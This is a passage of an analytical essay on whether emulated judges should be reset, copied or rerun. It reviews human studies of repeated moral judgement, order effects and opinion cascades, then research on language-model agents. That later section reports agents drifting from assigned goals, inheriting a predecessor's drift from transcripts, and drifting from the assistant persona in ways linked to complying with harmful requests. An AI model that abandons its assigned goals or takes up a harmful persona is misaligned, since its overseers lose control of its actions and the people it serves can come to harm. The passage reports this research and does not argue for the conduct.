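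The mistakes show that a single step can hide important evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations seemed to support it because they called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, and that one had finished college, but this evidence was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. In most of the false claims that passed under the more ordinary rule, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

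True claims also failed when the evidence was indirect. One reviewer conveyed a good opinion of a film by describing its heroine's bad days: an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck that belches smoke in a traffic jam, a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. The reviewer never states that the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole suggests it, so a judge who sees only a sentence or two would probably miss it.

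No group of judges read a complete multi-step argument, so the experiment cannot show how much dividing the argument reduced accuracy. The closest comparison is between the last two rows of the table, and Ought said it found no significant difference between them.

Reading a review resembles moral deliberation more than programming does, because the right interpretation depends on tone, emphasis and what the writer leaves out. But the experts deliberately chose claims with clear answers. In settlement, no one already knows the answer in the way that Ebert knew what he meant, and the hardest questions are presumably those on which nobody would be 90 per cent sure.

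### Skills that pass from person to person

People can pass on what they have learned by demonstration as well as through written notes. In experiments that the psychologists Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen published in 2008, chains of people made paper aeroplanes or built towers from dry spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person had only a few minutes, but newcomers could watch their predecessors work before taking over. Later planes flew further and later towers stood taller. This is good evidence that a skill can accumulate in a group even though no member stays. However, the experiments compared later members of a chain with earlier ones, so they do not show whether one person who practised for the same total time would have done better.

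More contact does not always help. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) had groups play a computer game in which they combined ingredients to make a medicine. When everybody could learn from everybody else, the players tended to settle on the same line of development. Partly connected groups kept different lines going for longer, could then combine them, and produced better solutions. This suggests a partial answer to Hanson, since separate learners can sometimes pool what they make even if nobody can merge their minds. But the game had fixed rules for combining recipes, and there are no such rules for combining an understanding of physics with a feeling for how small communities become cruel.

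Explanations can also hinder the person who receives them. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which people passed on strategies for using a tool, with strict limits on what each could tell the next. The researchers found that trying to pass on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person stopped experimenting too early. A handover note with a persuasive moral theory might likewise make a fresh judge do worse by discouraging it from testing its own reactions to many cases.

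Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person has but cannot fully put into words. Much of what a deliberator learns can be written in a note, such as the speed of a ship, the text of a treaty or the steps of a proof. Skill at a task is harder to write down, but a newcomer can often acquire it by watching and practising, especially if the results are easy to measure, as when someone builds a plane and can see immediately how well it flies.

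Taste and moral perception usually lack such a correction. A mathematician who senses that a problem is worth ten years of work may need most of those years to show that it was. Someone who has cared for dying people may notice that a polite question frightens a patient, but may be able to teach this skill only by pointing to one case after another. An apprentice who spends long enough with that person might learn to notice the same things. The apprentice can also pick up the teacher's prejudices this way, and in either case may report seeing more clearly.

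### A few long-lived specialists checked by fresh copies

Letting specialists study for decades and having fresh copies judge their reports would keep some of the slow learning that Hanson and Yudkowsky thought short sessions would lose. This arrangement also fits Zhu's point that ordinary reasoners can check results they could never have found. For questions about ships, populations and treaties, it seems clearly better than relying only on short sessions.

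The film-review experiment suggests that strict checkers of moral conclusions might stop most of the specialists' errors but also reject many of their best insights. The experiment's numbers should not be applied to emulations, because its judges were strangers working from short quotations, whereas a fresh copy could question the specialist for a week. The same kinds of failure still seem likely, since a conclusion that rests on many small observations has no single step that establishes it.

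The arrangement also separates values from specialist knowledge, though the two may work best in the same person. The critic who passed on the relay story compared a business owner, who knows what the business needs, with a lawyer, who knows what a contract can do. He expected an owner who also understood the law to write a better contract than the two would together. A fresh judge resembles the owner, because it still has the values the operators want to consult, and the specialist resembles the lawyer. The fresh judge might never ask whether settlers' children could refuse to serve on the ship, because it doesn't know that the ship needs every adult to keep running, while the specialist knows this but may no longer find it troubling.

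Another participant in that debate had designed complex devices in teams of about ten. In his experience, the members constantly had to explain things to one another, because a problem with a laser might be best solved by changing an algorithm. He thought a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, would fail completely. This is one person's experience of engineering, but it gives the operators a reason to let some checkers learn part of the specialist's subject before they judge.

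The operators could give a fresh copy six months as the specialist's apprentice. That is long enough to learn some things that a note would omit, and short enough that the copy may still remember what used to trouble it. But if the specialist's values have drifted, it could pass on the drift during those months. To reduce this risk, the operators could train two specialists from day zero with different tutors, forbid them to communicate, and give each a separate apprentice. If both apprentices then read the colony's charter and say that it would humiliate the people born under it, their judgment is less likely to be due to one tutor's influence, though it could still be due to a weakness in the mind they all started from.

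The operators would still have to decide what to do when a specialist holds a strong conviction for reasons that no fresh copy can follow. Ignoring all such convictions would waste much of the benefit of long study, but acting on them would mean trusting the judge who has had the most time to drift. The operators could follow Yudkowsky's rule that preventing an outcome takes less agreement than causing one, and treat an unexplained conviction as grounds for delaying the ships but not for launching them.

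## Experiments that repeat a judgement or a group process

A fresh copy that checks a specialist's report has never seen the question before. Nobody can ask a living person the same question twice under those conditions, because by the second time they either remember the first attempt or have changed since. Psychologists can come fairly close by asking one person twice, or by giving several similar groups the same task and comparing the results. These experiments give some idea of how much a rerun might change a human verdict and how much another copy would add.

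### A second guess from the same person

The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008. They asked volunteers eight general-knowledge questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess for each question, from some people immediately and from others three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

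In *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in Belgium after publicly registering their plan. The table gives the average squared error in both experiments, so lower figures are better.

| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, no delay | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
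| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, no delay | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The gain is real but small. In the largest group, the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) fell from 24.3 to 23.3 percentage points. Second guesses were worse than first ones, so people had probably not looked up the answers in between, and the gain came from the errors in the two guesses partly cancelling.

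It is less clear that waiting between guesses helps, and Steegen and colleagues called the evidence mixed. In the original experiment, averaging the two guesses reduced the error of the first by about 18 per cent after a three-week delay, compared with 8 per cent with no delay. In the replication the figures were 10 and 8 per cent, which is no real difference. When the average was compared with the second guess instead, the delay helped in the replication but showed no clear benefit in the original data.

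A Dutch casino chain later supplied far more data. In each of three years, its visitors guessed how many small objects were in a transparent container, and the best guessers shared €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed the 1.2 million guesses. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. The average of ten guesses by one person was slightly less accurate than the average of one guess each from two people.

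Their explanation divides the error of a person's guess into three parts:

error = μ + u + v.

Here μ is the error that the whole population shares, u is a lasting error peculiar to that person, and v is noise that differs from one guess to the next. Let τ² be the variance of u and σ² the variance of v. An endless series of guesses by one person averages away the noise and leaves an expected squared error of μ² + τ². Single guesses from T people average to μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

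T = 1 + σ²/τ².

After removing the improvement that came with practice, van Dolder and van den Assem estimated T at about 1.5. The lasting personal error therefore had about twice the variance of the noise, and even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be worth less than one guess each from two people. In the effective-number formula for copies, this corresponds to a correlation ρ of two-thirds. Averaging more guesses, whether from one person or many, does not remove μ. In 2015 the average of all 407,622 guesses was still 86 per cent too high, even with the type of average best suited to such data.

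If errors about settlement divide in the same way, scanning a second person would help more than running any number of copies of the first. The comparison is limited, though, because a wrong estimate of the number of casino chips in a container is simply an error. Two people may disagree about settlement because their values differ, and the operators may want to consult exactly those values.

The casino data also show a benefit from delay. The correlation between a person's two guesses fell from above 0.8 when they were entered at the same moment to about 0.5 when they were entered several weeks apart. The gain from averaging rose from 16–18 per cent to about 30 per cent. People chose when to guess, so something other than the delay may explain part of the difference.

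It is hard to say which of these figures a rerun would resemble. A reset makes a copy forget its first guess completely, so it cannot cling to that guess or deliberately move away from it. This should make two runs more independent than two guesses made during one casino visit. But a reset also restores the copy's earlier mood, knowledge and habits, which should make the runs more alike than guesses made several weeks apart. A living person cannot forget a guess completely while staying otherwise the same, so these experiments can't separate the two effects.

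Operators may be able to make copies' judgements more independent. *Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy* (Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging one person's repeated estimates of how many objects they see works better when the estimates depend less on one another. Giving each copy its briefing material in a different order might have a similar effect, though nobody knows whether a result about estimating numbers of objects extends to moral arguments.

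### Philosophers and the order of cases

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012) tested whether years of training in moral reasoning make people's judgements less sensitive to how cases are presented. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, they gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. Order affected all the groups by similar amounts.

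The pair then tried to make the effect disappear. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. In one case, a person could save the five by flipping a switch to divert it onto a track where it would kill one. In another, saving them required pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or, for half the participants, pulling a lever that dropped someone into its path.

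Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). They rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it followed one of the other cases. Of those who read about the switch first, 24 per cent gave pushing and switching the same rating, compared with 45 per cent of those who read about pushing first. So order affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two acts.

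Philosophers were as susceptible as the others. So were those who claimed expertise on these very cases, and those who said that they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among 99 professors who specialized in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts equally in one order and 56 per cent in the other. (That difference is larger than for the remaining philosophers, but the group is too small for much to rest on it.)

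Half of the participants were told to reflect by thinking of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected their answers just as much.

Wording had an even larger effect. In a second set of problems, people chose between saving some lives for certain and gambling on saving all or none. Among the philosophers, 32 per cent gambled when the outcomes were described as people who would "be saved", and 79 per cent did when the same outcomes were described as people who would "die". The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 per cent.

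This may be less irrational than it looks. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", in which case the two wordings describe different situations. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the same wording should then have the same effect wherever it appears, but in their data it had less effect on a second problem, after people had seen a similar one in the opposite wording. They also thought experts on the topic would know the numbers were meant exactly. They left open the possibility of another rational explanation.

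The 2012 experiment also suggested that the order of cases affects which general principles people endorse. The doctrine of double effect holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after one order of cases and 46 per cent after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the effect did not replicate. This is somewhat reassuring for long deliberation, since a principle that a judge adopts by accident could influence every later conclusion. The effect of order on judgements about particular cases looks solid, and *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, says that later work has confirmed it.

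Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave the questions to different people in different orders, which shows how order changes the average answer but not which individuals it would have moved. The operators could run one judge twice from the same saved state, once with each order. The judge would have no memory of the other run, so the operators could see how order affects that judge's answers.

The evidence is weaker because these participants thought quickly. Even those told to reflect typically spent about a minute and a half on the first case, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain after a week of study. It seems unwise to assume that a week would remove it, and wrong to treat a questionnaire as a test of long deliberation.

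The weaker effect of wording on the second problem suggests a drawback of resetting. Somebody who has seen both wordings can notice that they encourage opposite answers. A copy that is reset after seeing only one cannot, and the next copy starts out equally naive. Frequent resets might therefore keep the judge at the stage where wording has most influence. The operators could easily put both wordings in every briefing, but they would have to think of the alternative wording themselves.

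### The same moral question a week later

Moral judgements also vary when order and wording stay fixed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed.

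On average, 49 per cent of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent moved from one side of the seven-point scale to the other. Those reversals were large, at about three and a half points. More than half of the participants reversed at least one judgement.

To test whether people had changed their ratings because they had thought of better reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the participants a third time after another week, and 241 gave usable answers. Changes made for better reasons should mostly have lasted, but people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Only about 16 per cent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and some of those had not changed their ratings. Much of the change therefore looks like noise, although someone still working through a hard problem might also change a rating more than once.

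In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) held up to ten sessions over two weeks in which participants (30 in one experiment and 82 in another) chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The same six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants were less likely to recognize them.

In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney. The second would gain 20 years and had waited seven. The patients also differed in weight, how many elderly relatives depended on them, and how much they would be able to work. Participants gave their own more frequent answer about 86 per cent of the time. Across the hard pairs in both experiments, participants departed from their usual answer roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time. In the second experiment's easy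 pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, they did so at most 1 per cent of the time. Participants were also less consistent on pairs they found difficult or took longer to decide.

A majority vote deals well with this kind of variation. If a judge gives their usual answer in 86 per cent of sessions, and the sessions are independent, a majority of three sessions gives that answer about 95 per cent of the time. These participants typically decided in five to seven seconds, so a deliberator with a week might be steadier. But settlement is much harder than choosing between two patients, and these participants' answers were less stable on harder choices.

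The bigger problem for emulation is that every copy inherits the view the judge held on the day of the scan. If she wavers on settlement as these people did, the copies may agree with one another far more than her own answers agreed from week to week, and the operators could mistake that agreement for a stable opinion.

Scanning her again on another day may be impossible, since high-resolution microscopy of a whole brain would probably require taking it apart. The operators could instead interview her repeatedly before the scan. They could also let the emulation live through several ordinary weeks, save it on different days, and start some copies from each saved state. This would allow a little drift, but probably much less than the variation it would reveal.

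### Forgetting a choice without undoing it

People with severe amnesia are the nearest human counterpart to a deliberator whose memories the operators have erased.

Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, studied how people's preferences change after a choice. In such experiments, a person rates a set of items, chooses between two that they rated about equally, and then rates them all again. People tend to raise their rating of the chosen item and lower their rating of the rejected one. The usual explanation was that people feel uncomfortable about rejecting something good, and reduce the discomfort by deciding it was not so good. This process seems to require remembering the choice.

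Lieberman and colleagues found that making a choice changed the attitudes of amnesic patients as much as those of people with normal memory. Distracting healthy participants with a second task made no difference either. They concluded that a choice can alter a person's attitude fairly automatically, even if the person doesn't remember making it.

If this is right, even a judge's own choices could leave traces that remain after her memory of them is erased. Suppose the settlement judge casts a provisional vote for launching the ships, and the operators then erase her memory of voting. She might return to the question feeling slightly more favourable towards the ships, and without remembering the vote, she couldn't try to correct for that feeling. A full reset would remove the feeling too.

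The Paris Brain Institute's *Cognitive dissonance* (2017) describes a later study by Mariam Chammat and Lionel Naccache in which past choices changed people's preferences only when the people remembered them. If that is right, erasure would work better than Lieberman and colleagues' result suggests, at least for this one effect.

The method can also show a change in preference where none occurred. Suppose someone prefers one picture to another but, through random error, first gives both the same rating. They will probably choose the picture they prefer, and their second ratings will probably show the preference too. The choice will then appear to have created a preference that already existed. Patients with amnesia would show the same pattern, so one would expect similar results in both groups even if nobody's preferences had changed.

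The human evidence for this change is therefore weak, but the argument for preferring a reset does not depend on it. Two decades of experiments have not settled what traces even a choice between two items leaves. Operators would need to know what those traces are to erase them, but not to reset the emulation.

The briefing could bring the effect back after a reset. If remembering a choice is what alters a preference, then reading "you voted for the ships last time" might have some of the same effect. No experiment described here tested that on a reader with no memory of the choice. But leaving earlier verdicts out of the briefing is easy and would also keep a copy from repeating a verdict merely to seem consistent.

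### The same market in separate worlds

In the experiments so far, each person judged alone, and judgements varied because of noise, order, wording or the day. When people can see one another's choices, small early accidents can grow into large differences.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 participants could listen to songs they did not know and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without any information about other people. The researchers divided the rest among separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. If quality alone decided success, the same songs would have been the most downloaded in every world.

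Social influence widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs and made it harder to predict which songs would become popular. Both effects grew when the researchers strengthened the influence. The best songs (judged by what people chose independently) still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. A later experiment with a quite different pool of participants gave similar results.

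A toy calculation shows how strong such an effect can be among the 48 settlement judges. Start with one "yes" and one "no" on a board, and let each judge in turn copy one of the verdicts already there, picked at random. A particular sequence with k yes votes and 48 − k no votes has probability

k!(48 − k)!/49!

and there are 48!/(k!(48 − k)!) such sequences. The two multiply to 1/49, so every result from 0 to 48 yes votes is equally likely. A split at least as lopsided as 36 to 12 then occurs 53 per cent of the time. If each judge tossed a coin instead, it would occur less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A large majority is strong evidence that independent judges are not just guessing, but among judges who copy one another it may show only who spoke first.

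The results for the best songs suggest that real people keep some judgement of their own. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested how far this protects a group from false information. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they reversed the popularity ranking in a similar market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false ranking came true over time. The very best songs recovered, which is partly why the market as a whole did not simply adopt the reversed order. Operators who misreport an early vote, by accident or on purpose, might likewise bring about the result they announced, unless the arguments on the other side are very strong.

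Political opinions can behave like the songs. Macy, Deri and colleagues ran two experiments with 4,581 people in all, reported in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). Before giving their own opinion on an issue, participants in some worlds could see how earlier supporters of each party had answered. Those in the control group could not. Republicans and Democrats disagreed much more when they could see the earlier answers.

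Macy and colleagues found that Republicans adopted some positions and Democrats opposed them in one world, while in another the parties had swapped sides. Larger divisions were less predictable. Someone who saw only one world would probably have attributed its divisions to each party's deep values, an explanation that would have sounded convincing but failed in another world.

Copies of one judge start with no rival parties, but the operators could easily create some. If they appoint one team to develop the case for settlement and another the case against it, the members may begin to treat unrelated questions as matters of team loyalty. Randomly reassigning the copies to teams between questions would be a simple precaution.

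These experiments bear on how operators should divide an ensemble. If 48 judges deliberate in one room, the operators get only one independent outcome, however many votes they count. Six rooms of eight judges would give them six independent outcomes for about the same computing power, and differences between rooms would show how much depends on the early speakers. However, smaller rooms pool less knowledge. Operators can use a saved state to start every room with exactly the same members, which is impossible in experiments on living people.

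Identical members could make cascades weaker or stronger. In the music market, participants differed in taste, so the first counts depended on who happened to come first. Copies have the same taste, which removes that source of variation, though differences in briefing or random noise may still make them differ. But copies are also equally prone to follow others. If the copied judge is a conformist, the group has no stubborn member to stop a cascade.

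### Groups that exchange reasons

Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is closer to what the settlement judges would do. Organizers invite a sample of the public, give everyone the same balanced briefing materials, and assign people to small groups with trained moderators. The groups discuss an issue and question experts in larger sessions. Each participant answers a questionnaire in private before and after the discussions.

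Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 of these polls, covering 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue it discussed. They looked for three changes that critics of group discussion expect: opinions within a group becoming more alike (homogenization), a group's average moving towards the end of the scale it was already nearer (polarization), and opinions moving towards those of socially advantaged members (domination). They found that none of the three was a routine or strong effect of the discussions.

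This result need not conflict with the two experiments on separate worlds, because the studies measured different things. Suppose ten groups all begin with an average of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Five polarize by moving to 70, and five do the opposite by moving to 50. There is no polarization on average, but the average opinion in a participant's group now differs by 20 points depending on which kind of group they were in. Luskin and colleagues showed that discussion does not systematically push groups in the directions that critics feared. To show that parallel groups reach the same conclusion, a study would have to compare how far apart the groups were before and after they talked.

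That comparison is harder with people than with copies. Randomly formed groups of people start with different averages because they have different members. If individual opinions typically lie 25 points from the mean, the averages of 15-member groups would typically lie about 6.5 points from it before anybody spoke. Groups of copies would start with no such differences, so nearly any gap that opened between them would come from the briefing, the discussion or chance.

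*Beyond Polarization* (2026) concluded that the standard measures may miss complicated rearrangements of opinion. It also found that changes of opinion after deliberation were related to which well-reasoned arguments people took up. This is mildly encouraging for the settlement judges, since a group that responds to good arguments isn't guided only by the first speaker. But the finding is a correlation, and people may also judge an argument to be good because they already like its conclusion.

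Several features of a Deliberative Poll might protect its groups from the cascades seen in the music market. Participants hear reasons, whereas the website showed only what other people had chosen. They all receive the same balanced materials, so a consideration isn't overlooked just because nobody mentioned it early. A moderator can draw out quieter members. Participants give their final answers in private, and the group does not have to agree on a verdict. In the other experiments, participants answered one after another, so the earliest answers had many chances to influence later ones.

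The exchange of reasons and the private answers seem most likely to matter, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the features one at a time. People may also hold firmer opinions about established political issues than about unfamiliar songs, whatever the format of the discussion. If that is the main explanation, the polls are less reassuring, because settlement is a new question on which most people have no firm view.

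There is better evidence for keeping some judgements independent. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) describes an experiment on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. The researchers randomly varied whether users could see other people's forecasts before posting their own. Across 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings announcements, forecasts made blind were clearly better. Copying can help the person who copies but make the group's average worse, because the average loses what only that person knew.

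*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* covered 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, with more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people. Some participants could see the crowd's current answer before giving their own. This led to herding and worse answers in some cases but not all.

When copies of one mind adopt one another's judgements, how much private knowledge is lost depends on how different their briefings are. If all 48 judges have read the same pages, they have little to lose. If each has heard different evidence, the first independent vote is the only record of what each judge concluded from that evidence before hearing the rest.

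Researchers could test much of this on living people before anyone builds an emulation. They could give the same balanced materials to many small groups and let half of them see a running count of votes. Within each half, some groups would exchange reasons and the rest would only vote. If the groups that exchange reasons reach similar conclusions even when they can see the count, exchanging reasons probably prevents cascades. If their conclusions differ widely, the operators should hide the count and be wary of any discussion in which the judges can infer the count from who is speaking.

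## Observations of language-model agents that are reset and copied

Researchers routinely return language models to an earlier state, which they can't do with a living person. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that ordinary use doesn't change. During a conversation, the model's output depends on these weights and on the text so far, which must fit into a limited space called the context window. When a user opens a new conversation, the model starts again from the same weights with an empty window. Developers can also run many copies at once. Asking the same question repeatedly can produce different answers because the model picks its words partly at random. An agent is a language model with tools, such as software for trading shares, that let it act over many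 steps.

Short sessions, resets, parallel copies and reruns therefore already exist for these systems. But language models do not reproduce anybody's brain, and most of the tests used set tasks rather than moral questions. After a week of work, a language model's weights are also unchanged, and the transcript contains nearly everything about the model that is new. An emulated judge would also have new habits, moods and attachments that no transcript records. Findings about how a record misleads a fresh reader should therefore carry over to emulations better than findings about how a mind changes with time.

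### Goals and manner during a session

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models from 2024 in charge of an imaginary investment fund. Each agent's opening instructions were either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, and the available shares served one goal at the expense of the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no order to change goals. The drift score was the fall in the proportion of the budget that the agent spent on its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80 per cent to 60 per cent, for example, gave a score of 0.2.

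When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every case. With such help, the best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Departing from an instruction differs somewhat from the kind of drift that matters for a deliberator. An agent told to ignore emissions may start to consider them because its training favours doing so, and the lopsided scores fit this explanation. But agents told to cut emissions also moved towards profit, which is harder to explain that way. Arike and colleagues found that drift went together with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the record as it got longer, which looks more like habit than a change of mind.

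Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with seven newer models or variants and found practically no drift over 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, which they had kept from the original four models, still drifted. They also used stricter instructions, which may explain some of the improvement.

A model can also drift in manner and character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 characters. The activity differed mainly according to how closely the character resembled the model's usual helpful assistant, with roles such as consultant and reviewer at the near end and ghost and bard at the far end. They then measured where replies fell on this scale in conversations of up to 15 turns, using 100 conversations for each of four kinds of topic. The models stayed near the assistant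 end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when a user talked through emotional troubles or discussed the nature of AI. The further away a model was, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request, though the link was moderate.

The settlement judge's work would be more like the philosophical conversations than the coding, so tests on practical tasks may make long deliberation look safer than it is. But those conversations were about the model itself, and a discussion of starships might be less disturbing.

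Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message predicted quite well where the model's reply would fall, but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They concluded that a model's position depended more on that message than on its earlier position. The drift in the earlier formulas, by contrast, builds up with time. If a disturbing conversation partner causes the change, a reset will help only until the partner speaks again. Drift can also come from the length of the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews studies in which the opening instructions lost influence as the text grew, in one case within eight rounds. A reset should work well against this kind of drift, because it puts the instructions back at the front of a short text.

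As a third remedy, Lu and colleagues kept the relevant internal activity within its normal range. In two models this cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Operators of an emulation might want to hold a judge's mood steady in the same way while it continues to learn. They would first have to find the right activity in a human brain, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether a model constrained this way could still change its view for a good reason.

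### The same facts in a fresh conversation

The best evidence for resets comes from tasks in which the model learns what it needs one piece at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. In one puzzle, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. The answer is five hours. A model that has not yet been told about the melting may answer three hours, and then try to repair that answer instead of starting again.

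Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the information arrived in pieces over several messages than when the model got the original instruction at once. When all the pieces arrived together in one opening message, the models kept about 95 per cent of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had little effect by itself. For two of the models, they also tried repeating the information within the old conversation. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

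| How the model received the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one fresh message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece at a time, with earlier pieces repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Comparing the second and fourth rows comes close to a test of resetting. In both, the model gets all the information in a single message before its last answer. In the fourth row it also has the earlier conversation, including its own mistaken attempts, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. Repeating the facts at the end recovers only about half of what a fresh start would. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to offer complete solutions too early and then rely on them too much.

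The conversations also made results less predictable. A model's good runs on a question were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The gap was still around 30 points when randomness in word choice was reduced to a minimum. A single run would therefore be weak evidence of what the model could do, which is a reason to use reruns as well as resets.

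In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation. They attribute the losses to misunderstandings between user and model about what the user means, not to a lack of ability, and report that a method based on this view reduced the losses significantly. If they are right, operators might get some of the benefit of a reset by asking better questions.

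These tasks suit resets unusually well because everything worth keeping from the conversation fits in a few lines, unlike what a judge learns in two years of study.

### Work that passes from one session to the next

Developers face this problem whenever a task is too long for one context window. VentureBeat quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that for its agents "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". To address this, Anthropic had a first agent set up the project, and later agents each make a little progress and leave files for their successors. The programmers in the relay experiment worked similarly.

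Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when its context window was nearly full, so the engineers added resets. When they used the same software with Claude Opus 4.5, the problem was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". A session length that suits one mind may be wasteful for its successor, so the operators of the settlement project might have to measure the right length again for each person they scan, and perhaps each time they save a judge who has learned something.

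The engineers also found it hard to predict which parts of a session a later session would need, and warned that discarding the wrong parts can cause failures. They therefore keep a complete log outside the context window, and an agent can read selected parts of it, including what came just before a particular moment. Fresh judges could use a similar archive to check a suspicious sentence in a handover note against the original record. But they would have to suspect the sentence first, and they could read only a small part of the archive in a week. The engineers' account describes their own company's product and gives no figures on how often discarded material caused trouble.

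A complete record can mislead a fresh reader. In the central experiment by Menon and colleagues, GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 quarters and drifted from its goal. Another model then received the original instructions and the full transcript, and ran the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted when they ran the fund alone, adopted their predecessor's drift and generally increased it, so r in the earlier formula for handover notes was above 1 for them. Models that write out their reasoning before they act resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

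In another version, the agents had to minimize emissions for 32 quarters and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini ran the fund through the first phase and for ten quarters after the switch, then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models worked out that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly. But they did not sell the low-emission shares they had inherited, although the instructions covered those too. A fresh settlement judge might similarly reject its predecessors' reasoning but leave in place a shipyard they had ordered.

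Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when a model reads its own record. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they changed its opening instructions to say that the goal was low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

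Several models that were sound alone became unsound after reading a bad record, which weakens the argument that a sound reader will produce a sound page. These results do not show how much drift a written note would pass on. A transcript repeats the predecessor's pattern of action dozens of times, while a note might mention it only once, or might leave out the evidence that it was a mistake. Language models may also be more likely than people to continue a pattern, because they learned by continuing text. Menon and colleagues also ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room and concluded that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

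### When copies and models agree

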